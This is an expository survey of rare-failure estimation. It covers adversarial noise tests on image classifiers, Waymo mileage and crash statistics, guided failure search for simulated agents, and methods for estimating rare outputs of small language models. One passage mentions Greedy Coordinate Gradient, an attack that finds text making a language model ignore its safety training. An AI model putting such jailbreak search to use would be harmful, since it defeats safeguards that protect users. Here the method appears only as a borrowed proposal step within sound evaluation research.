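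The half-space relation largely reconciles the two papers. If a flat boundary lies at the distance of the attack and the noise is $k$ times as long as the attack, the boundary is $\sqrt{n}/k$ standard deviations away. For CIFAR-10, with $n = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10$, this is 5.5 standard deviations, and the failure rate is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. A failure rate of 1% requires noise about 24 times as long as the attack, or 167 times for ImageNet. Ford and colleagues used noise of this size, while Sutton and colleagues used noise at most ten times as long as the attack.

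Sutton and colleagues found far more errors than a flat boundary would produce. At ten times the attack's length, 2,000 draws revealed an error on 41% of the CIFAR-10 images, whereas a flat boundary would give about 0.003%. One possible reason is that their attacks missed the nearest errors. A boundary at about 60% of the measured distance would explain the result.

Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary, the number of random perturbations needed to find an error grows exponentially with the dimension. This holds if the noise stays a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. A tester can avoid this problem by using larger noise, as long as people can still recognise the image.

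The two papers disagree about how much training with noise improves resistance to attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, while Sutton and colleagues found little improvement and a large loss of accuracy. Training with noise also doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images. One CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

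*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves a theorem that helps to explain why a tester may have to try more distant inputs to learn about nearby errors. Suppose each input consists of $n$ random bits and the system fails on half of all inputs. Almost every input is then within about $\sqrt{n}$ bit changes of a failure, but a tester who chooses a list of nearby inputs in advance cannot reliably find a failure unless the list grows faster than any power of $n$.

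An adaptive method can find a nearby failure efficiently. It goes through the bits in order and, at each one, draws random values for the remaining bits to estimate the probability of failure. If changing the current bit would raise this probability enough, it makes the change. Most of the inputs it tests along the way are far from the starting point. Etesami and colleagues prove that any efficient method must test inputs further away than the failure it is looking for. Their theorem covers failure regions of any shape and assumes that the tester learns only whether each input fails, whereas an attacker with access to the gradient has more information.

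Researchers still develop measures based on noise. Levene and Harris (2026) propose one in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. It treats the network as a black box and gives a probable upper bound on its mean squared error for a given amount of noise. Such a bound describes typical noise, so we can learn little from it about the worst perturbation of the same size.

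### Failure rates far below one in a billion

Ford and colleagues chose noise large enough to make errors common, whereas Webb and colleagues kept the perturbations small and used multilevel splitting to measure how rare the errors were. In their image tests, Webb and colleagues changed each pixel value by a random amount drawn uniformly from between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The score is the network's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the right one, both taken before the network converts its outputs into probabilities.

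With the usual settings, the method keeps the top tenth of 10,000 perturbed copies in each round and duplicates them to bring the total back to 10,000. It then moves each copy through 1,000 small random steps that keep every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. If the method rejects more than about 77% of a copy's steps, it halves that copy's step size for the next round. Otherwise it increases the step size by 2%.

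In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the method to return zero if its estimate of the failure probability fell below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. With the settings above, reaching this floor takes 109 rounds and around a billion runs of the network. Random sampling would need about $10^{109}$ runs to expect a single failure at that probability.

Webb and colleagues checked the method against known answers on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification, which proves whether any input in a given range causes a failure, had already settled 500 questions about this network and shown that failures existed in 172 cases. Random sampling with 10 billion draws found no failure in 8 of these cases, while splitting found one in all 172. Neither method reported a failure in the other 328 cases. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds,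 compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

Networks that take images have far more inputs, but splitting again agreed with random sampling wherever both were feasible. For small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with 5 billion random draws. For a network with about 2 million parameters, they could run only 5 million draws, which took an hour per estimate, while splitting took 5 to 15 minutes.

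But random sampling could not confirm estimates much below $10^{-9}$. The evidence for the smaller estimates is that 30 repeated runs gave similar results and that the estimates stabilized as the number of steps increased. This suggests that random error was small, but all the runs could still have missed the same isolated failure region.

Webb and colleagues also compared splitting with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that can certify an image as safe. The method calculates a region that contains every output the network could produce under the allowed perturbations. If every output in that region gives the right label, no failure exists. The region also includes outputs the network can't produce, so the method may reject safe images and gives a lower bound on the share of safe images. Splitting gives an upper bound, apart from sampling error, because an image with a failure rate below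 the floor may still have failures.

The certification method ran out of memory for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 0.3, even on a fairly small MNIST network. Splitting still worked, and showed that training the network to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 improved its resistance to perturbations of 0.2, but that its resistance to those of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

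A failure rate below the floor offers little protection against an attacker. Suppose an MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with one harmful direction, and the network fails when the average change in those directions exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. An attacker can cause a failure by changing every pixel in its harmful direction by slightly more than half the allowed amount, $\varepsilon$. Under random perturbations, the failure rate is about $10^{-141}$, so splitting would return zero.

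The input distribution is also narrow. Zhang et al. (2022) object in *PRoA* that this kind of analysis covers only changes added to individual pixels. Their method bounds the probability of failure when a random function transforms the image.

### Whether natural images are concentrated

All these tests add artificial noise to a given image. The argument that a constant error rate implies errors close to almost every input applies to natural images only if their distribution is also concentrated.

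Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by looking for regions that contain a given share of the images but have as few other images as possible nearby. In most settings, a hypothetical classifier that failed only in such a region would be far more robust than the best trained networks, so concentration cannot be the only reason networks are vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier found a region that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. However, such a region can exist even if no training method can produce a classifier that fails only there.

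Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain what natural images would have to be like for a robust classifier to exist. Scale the images so that they all fit in a ball of radius 1, and let $A$ be the region where the classifier gives some label. Let $S$ be the part of $A$ that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its edge, where no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the label. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes,

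$$\text{Vol}(S) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n\, \text{Vol}(A).$$

With $n = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $S$ has less than $10^{-68}$ of the volume of $A$. If the classifier is robust, most images of at least one class must lie in a region this small. Pal and colleagues call these distributions "concentrated", which is confusing because the concentration theorems require inputs that are widely spread.

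Small volume is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the regions of different classes are also well separated. They point out that people recognise images robustly, which suggests that natural images may meet these conditions. The proof does not give a general way to find the classifier.

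A classifier that makes no errors on unaltered images can still be vulnerable if the classes are not separated. If two images with different labels are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker can change both into the same image using perturbations shorter than $\varepsilon$, and no classifier can label both correctly. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derives a minimum error rate under attack from how much of the two classes an attacker can pair up in this way.

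In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volumes that image classes occupy. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With values this large, a well-known theorem on the inevitability of adversarial examples gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative.

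These boxes may be too small. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rotated, cropped and otherwise altered to produce at least 30,000. A box around a few hundred photographs and their variants might not contain other photographs of the same seeds. The box for all the classes together was also tiny, with $\lambda = 2.31$ at the highest resolution. Most of the effect therefore comes from properties that all the photographs share, and is weak evidence about whether the classes are well separated.

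### Resolution and robustness in 2026

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks trained on images of seeds, images of food and AI-generated images. For the AI-generated images, the task was to identify the generator. They recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows their results for the most robust network in each case and the total length of the change, calculated from those results.

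| Images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | $7.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks became easier at higher resolution in the sense that each pixel had to change less. The total length of the change increased, but by less than the length of the images, which grew by a factor of 6.25. If the network tolerated the same noise at both resolutions, the half-space relation would keep the total length of the change constant, and the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. It fell by factors of about 6 to 23, which is a weaker effect in the same direction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open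 whether the effect comes from geometry, the images or the design of the networks.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and resolution, adversarial training was still the best of the defences tested. But even the most robust networks were easy to fool at 400 by 400 pixels. A typical change of less than two brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value was enough to mislead them on 90% of the images of seeds and food, and half a level was enough for the AI-generated pictures.

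## Driving systems and simulated agents: miles driven and crashes searched for

Testing a self-driving car on public roads is random sampling from real traffic. Each mile takes time and money and puts other people at some risk, whereas a tester can add noise to a photograph millions of times. Before self-driving cars went into service, developers and regulators wanted to know how much road testing would show that the cars were safe.

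In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

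The table shows the distances for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
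| Show that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement in the fatality rate. With 5 billion miles, the chance is only 50%. For a 5% improvement, the required distance rises from 11 billion to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also treat the fatality rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 in the 19 years before 2013. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

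### What 271 million miles measured

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven far enough to test some of these predictions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over that distance, there would be about 1,020 crashes at the human rate, compared with about 180 at Waymo's. With about 180 crashes, the random error in Waymo's rate is about 7%.

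The human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo's analysis assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The reduction in crashes in which an airbag deployed was also 82%, with no correction.

The human benchmark varies by city far more than Waymo's own rate does. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers 6.71, a reduction of 90%. In Phoenix the rates were 0.56 and 1.95, a reduction of 71%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the institute's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But ABC7 San Francisco's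 *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's reduction for San Francisco as only 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix. The rates suggest that the two analyses count different crashes, so their results need not match. Both find a large reduction overall, but its size in any one city depends heavily on how the comparison is made.

Serious injuries are rarer, but the difference is still clear, with about 3 such crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths meaningfully. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's first target. If Waymo's true fatality rate were 80% below the national rate, it would need about 580 million miles for an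 80% chance of showing an improvement with the same confidence.

These calculations ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions. The more realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose a car's fatality rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is the higher one. After 100 million miles without a death, that chance falls to 1.4%. For a regulator who started at 50%, it would fall only to 11%. Two regulators could therefore disagree about whether the same miles are enough because of evidence gathered before the car went on the road.

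### Failures in construction zones

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes two of the incidents behind the order. Three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were blocking traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already paused freeway service in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

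The order is consistent with the 82% figure, because a car that drives into a construction zone and hits nothing adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, even if it endangers workers. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas.

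Mileage measures common harms well, but a dangerous situation that cars rarely encounter may not show up in the total. Suppose a situation occurs once every 10 million miles and leads to an injury crash one time in ten. In 271 million miles, the fleet meets it about 27 times and has about three crashes as a result, too few to notice among 180. If the company then expands to roads where the situation is a hundred times as common, this change in the input distribution adds one injury crash per million miles and more than doubles the overall rate, even though the car is no worse than before.

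The three cars on Highway 101 also show why miles are not always independent draws. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next car to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. A million miles spread over a thousand cars can include many encounters with the same construction zone and none with any other.

Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet many of the situations that challenge human drivers, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. If they could not handle most of these, their crash rate would not be so low. This is a good argument for situations that arise regularly, but a low average crash rate is weak evidence about how the cars handle rarer ones.

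Developers can also search for difficult situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such a test covers many deadly situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. But it starts from human crashes, so it cannot reveal situations that are easy for people and hard for the software.

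### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind developed a more general way to search for failures. They studied two simulated agents that had learned by trial and error. One drove a car in a racing game and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body with 21 joint movements and failed if it fell over. Each run of the simulation, called an *episode*, began from a randomly drawn starting condition, which was the shape of the track for the car and a standing pose for the humanoid.

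The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training used. With a normal number of test episodes, the agent would probably have looked perfectly safe.

Multilevel splitting would not have worked well here, because the tester learned only whether the agent had failed, not how close it had come to failing. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished agent failed far too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from its training, when it was weaker and failed more often. They also gave the network the stage of training and, where relevant, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that it could distinguish weaker versions of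 the agent from stronger ones.

To find a failure, the search draws 10,000 random poses and runs the agent only on the one the predictor rates most dangerous. If the agent stays standing, the search draws another 10,000. This works because running the predictor takes far less compute than running an episode. For the car, the search draws 1,000 tracks at a time.

| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
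|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including training the predictor. Drawing ten times as many poses at each step further reduced the median number of episodes, from 33 to 11.

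Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This search took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. In one humanoid agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starting poses while still failing on others. Testing any system only on its past failures can miss others in the same way.

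The method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. The predicted probabilities can be too high or too low as long as their order is right, because the search uses only the order. If the final agent is a thousand times more reliable than an earlier one but tends to fail in the same poses, the search works just as well. But if training removes every old weakness and creates a new one, nothing in the earlier failures would lead the predictor to rank it highly.

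Guided testing also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so random testing could not rank them. With the same budget, guided testing picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. The last version would not have been a safe choice either, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

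### Why guided tests can still measure the rate

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to recover the original failure rate from guided tests. The computer draws a random starting condition $X$ and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(X)}$, where $f(X)$ is the predicted probability of failure. Otherwise it draws again. After $n$ episodes, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{\sqrt{f(X_i)}},$$

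where $C_i$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it did not, and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(X)}$ over random starting conditions. Calculating $Z$ takes many runs of the predictor but no episodes.

Suppose the predictor gives one pose a 4% chance of failure and another a 0.01% chance. The computer accepts the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.01, so the first is 20 times as likely to enter the test. A fall from the first pose then counts a twentieth as much as one from the second. The higher chance of selection and the lower weight cancel even if both predictions are wrong, because the same number determines both. The estimate is therefore correct on average as long as the predictor never gives zero probability to a condition that can cause failure.

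The square root is needed because the same pose does not always lead to the same result. If the predictions are accurate, sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{f}$ gives the smallest possible variance. Sampling in proportion to $f$ itself would use too many episodes on the most dangerous poses and too few on the rest.

A wrong predictor can still make a single estimate very misleading. Suppose 0.04% of poses cause a fall a quarter of the time, and the predictor gives them the correct probability. Another 0.01% always cause a fall, but the predictor gives them a probability of one in a million, the same as for harmless poses. The true failure rate is 0.02%, and each group contributes half of it.

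In a test of 1,000 episodes, about 167 start from the first group, and about 42 of these end in a fall. The second group appears in about 8% of such tests. The other 92% give an estimate of around 0.0001, half the true rate, and the tester can't tell from the results that it is too low. When a pose from the second group appears, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 0.0013, more than six times the true rate. The average over many tests is still the true rate, 0.0002.

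Uesato and colleagues give several reasons why this problem may be less serious in practice. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger, which requires extra episodes but is less likely to hide failures. For the humanoid, they chose a type of predictor that gives higher probabilities of failure to poses unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run random and guided tests side by side and use the random estimate if the random tests find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

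They could also check their estimates against 20 million random episodes of the humanoid, because simulated episodes took little computation. The guided estimates converged to the right rate. Guided testing needed about 3,000 times fewer episodes to find a fall, but only 34 times fewer to estimate the rate. The reduction was smaller for the rate because an accurate estimate requires sampling from every kind of dangerous pose that contributes much to the total, while the predictor only has to be right about one kind to find a failure.

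### Simulated traffic

A driving simulator needs a model of how other drivers behave. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) defined a base distribution for ordinary traffic and estimated the probability of an accident under it. They tested an entire driving system on a simulated highway, including the neural networks that interpret the sensor data. They used adaptive importance sampling, which uses the results of earlier runs to make dangerous traffic more common in later ones.

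In the same simulator, this was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling. Compared with driving on real roads, it was 10 to 300 times faster per processor, so with 100 processors it would be 1,000 to 30,000 times faster. Much of the gain over real roads comes from computing power, and random sampling in the simulator would benefit from it too.

Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains, of 1,000 to 100,000 times, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They used records of real driving to train the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. Most of those records are uneventful. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, the training method removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the moments that demand action, such as another driver running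 a red light.

Changing the vehicles' behaviour at only a few moments also keeps the weights manageable. If ten surrounding vehicles each make one decision a second for a minute, a run contains 600 decisions. Changing the probabilities of all 600 would give a weight with 600 factors, and the estimate could become useless, as with the 10,000 shifted coordinates in the opening example. If the probabilities change for only three decisions, the other 597 factors are exactly 1. Feng and colleagues can therefore speed up testing "without loss of unbiasedness".

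The speed-ups in these papers are hard to compare because they depend on how reliable the tested system is. Random sampling is slowest at finding failures in a very reliable car, so the same guided method gives a much larger speed-up there than on a mediocre one. Uesato and colleagues saw this with their two agents, where the speed-up was about 200 times for the car and 3,100 times for the more reliable humanoid.

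### The simulator's input distribution

The main objection to all these rates is that they hold only for the simulator's traffic. Importance sampling corrects for making the test traffic more dangerous than the simulator's ordinary traffic, but not for differences between that ordinary traffic and real traffic. Suppose a simulation puts the crash rate at one in 100 million miles, with a statistical error of 10%, and every crash involves a car cutting in sharply. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the simulated ones, the true rate is three times as high, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

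The humanoid's failure rate of one in 110,000 shows how much a failure rate can depend on the choice of inputs. Uesato and colleagues took the starting poses from runs of another trained agent. They left out the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall, to ensure that it was possible to stay standing. The rate therefore applies to poses that a competent agent had reached and recovered from, and would be a poor guide to how often the humanoid falls when pushed.

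Basing the simulation on real driving records reduces the problem, but the records can miss the rarest behaviour. Ten million miles of data have about a 10% chance of including something that happens once every 100 million miles. If the data don't include it, the developer must guess how often it happens or leave it out. A simulator without construction zones gives them a probability of zero, which no weight can correct.

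The simulated car may also behave differently from the real one. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by driving a real automated car on test tracks and using augmented reality to add virtual traffic, though a model still determined how the virtual vehicles behaved.

Real miles have an input distribution too. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive, because crash rates differ between parts of a city. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are only annual averages. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. For the service as it runs today, a crash rate measured on the road is still more trustworthy than a simulated one. It becomes less trustworthy when the company moves to a new city, or from city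 streets to freeways.

Simulated results can be useful even when nobody trusts the overall crash rate. A simulated crash gives engineers a specific situation to reproduce on a test track. They can also compare two versions of the software in the same simulated traffic, although the ranking may be wrong if the versions fail in different situations and the simulator doesn't match how often those situations occur on real roads.

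Another option is to measure the failure rate within one kind of situation. According to ABC News, California requires Waymo to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the cars return to the freeways. A tester can check this without knowing how often a car meets a construction zone. If a car passes through 300 zones without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1% per zone. But the tester still has to choose the 300 zones, and the bound applies only to zones drawn the same way.

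## Small language models: estimating outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four ways of estimating the probability of a rare output from far fewer samples than random sampling would need. Nobody can specify the distribution of text that people will type into a language model, so Wu and Hilton used artificial distributions that they could specify exactly. They tested the methods on outputs with known probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

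A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for how well it fits as the next token. In this experiment, the model always output the token with the highest logit, so its output depended only on the input. Wu and Hilton picked an arbitrary *target token* and counted any output of that token as a failure. The failure rate $p$ is the probability that a random input gives the target token the highest logit.

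The experiments used three small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each of the eight input distributions produces inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently of the others. One distribution draws English words and punctuation marks at their usual frequencies, so the result is a jumble. Another produces strings of hexadecimal digits. A third follows the pattern "A for …, R for …, C for …" and fills each gap with a random word that begins with the right letter.

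To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The estimation methods were limited to roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. A random sample of that many inputs has a 48% chance of producing the target token at least once if its probability is $10^{-5}$, but only a 0.007% chance if its probability is $10^{-9}$.

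### Searching for inputs that produce the target

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, and they differ in how they make the target token more common.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but changes how often each one appears. It starts with a batch of 256 ordinary random inputs. For each input, it calculates the gradient of the target's logit, which predicts how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. It averages these predictions to give every token a score $s$ at every position. It then multiplies each token's original probability by $e^{s/T}$, where a lower temperature $T$ gives the scores more weight, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If $T = 1$ and one token scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. The next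 batch comes from the new distribution, and after 256 batches the method averages the estimates from all of them.

ITGIS treats each token's contribution as separate. If the model outputs the target only when the last two input tokens are the same, no single token should get a high score, and ITGIS can't favour matching pairs.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can favour them, because it multiplies the probability of the whole input by $e^{M/T}$, where $M$ is the target's logit on that input. Drawing from this distribution directly is hard, so the method uses a random walk, as Driscoll and Maki did for growth factors. At each step it picks a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, which it accepts or rejects under the same kind of rule. It takes this way of proposing tokens from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for text that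 makes a language model ignore its safety training. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048.

Both methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target.

### Extrapolating from activations

*Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records either the logits or the numbers computed inside the network, called *activations*. It then estimates from their distribution how often more extreme values would occur, so it does not have to find an input that produces the rare output.

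The simplest version is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each input, it measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit and treats this gap as normally distributed. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of zero is five standard deviations below the mean, which gives a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four fitted constants. The method carries the same risk as extrapolating the tail of the growth factor.

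Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. The last step of the model turns 512 activations into logits by multiplying them by a fixed matrix. QLD records these activations for 65,536 random inputs and proceeds as follows:

1. It rescales and rotates the activations so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
2. It finds the shortest vector of rescaled activations that would make the model output the target. It then splits each recorded vector into a part $a$ along this direction and a remainder $b$.
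3. It combines every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target.

For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the values of $a$ and count how many lie in that interval instead of checking every pair.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ contribute equally to the target's appearance, and the target has probability $10^{-8}$. Random sampling needs about $10^8$ inputs to see it once. QLD needs around $10^4$, because it pairs a fairly large $a$ from one input with a fairly large $b$ from another. If only $a$ contributes, pairing does not reduce the number of inputs needed.

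The estimate is also correct only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, and they can be uncorrelated without being independent. If large values of $a$ never occur on the same inputs as large values of $b$, QLD will pair them anyway and its estimate will be too high. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved at first but levelled off below that of importance sampling, which indicates that the independence assumption was wrong.

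### Which methods won

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat p$ with a formula based on the Itakura–Saito divergence:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the researchers first passed each method's results through a fitted curve that turns zero into a small positive number. The baseline is the best constant guess, and random sampling can do little better than that when most of its estimates are zero. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

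| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

One of the two importance sampling methods did best in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The exception was Spanish text with the one-layer model, where QLD did best. Even the best results were not very accurate. A single estimate would have a loss of 1.48 if it were too low by a factor of 3.8 or too high by a factor of 11, and a loss of 2.62 if it were too low by a factor of 5.3 or too high by a factor of 36.

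ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on how tokens interact. On the "A for …" pattern with the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS had 2.30. But on hexadecimal digits with the same model, MHIS had a loss of 2.08, not much lower than the 2.48 for a constant guess.

The methods did not use quite the same amount of computation. Importance sampling also has to calculate gradients, and it needs new runs for every target token, whereas QLD can use the same 65,536 runs for all of them. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton, who did the work at the center, did not try them because the center was more interested in activation extrapolation.

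### How the scoring changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted curve because fitting it requires the true probabilities. In practice a tester would not have these, and would be left with the zeros. They also point out that the loss punishes underestimates much more than overestimates, which may not suit every use. Their alternative is

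$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+c)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

which they weight so that rare and very rare outputs count about equally. The small constant $c$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The power $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. With $\alpha = 2$ and $c = 0$, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

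Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The method draws its starting vectors from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to recorded activations.

With $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS beat QLD and both importance sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, QLD beat GA-AMLS. QLD tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens, so a loss that mainly penalizes underestimates favors it. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which the fitted curve had partly hidden. QLD might therefore suit a tester mainly worried about missing a failure, and GA-AMLS one who needs to avoid many false alarms.

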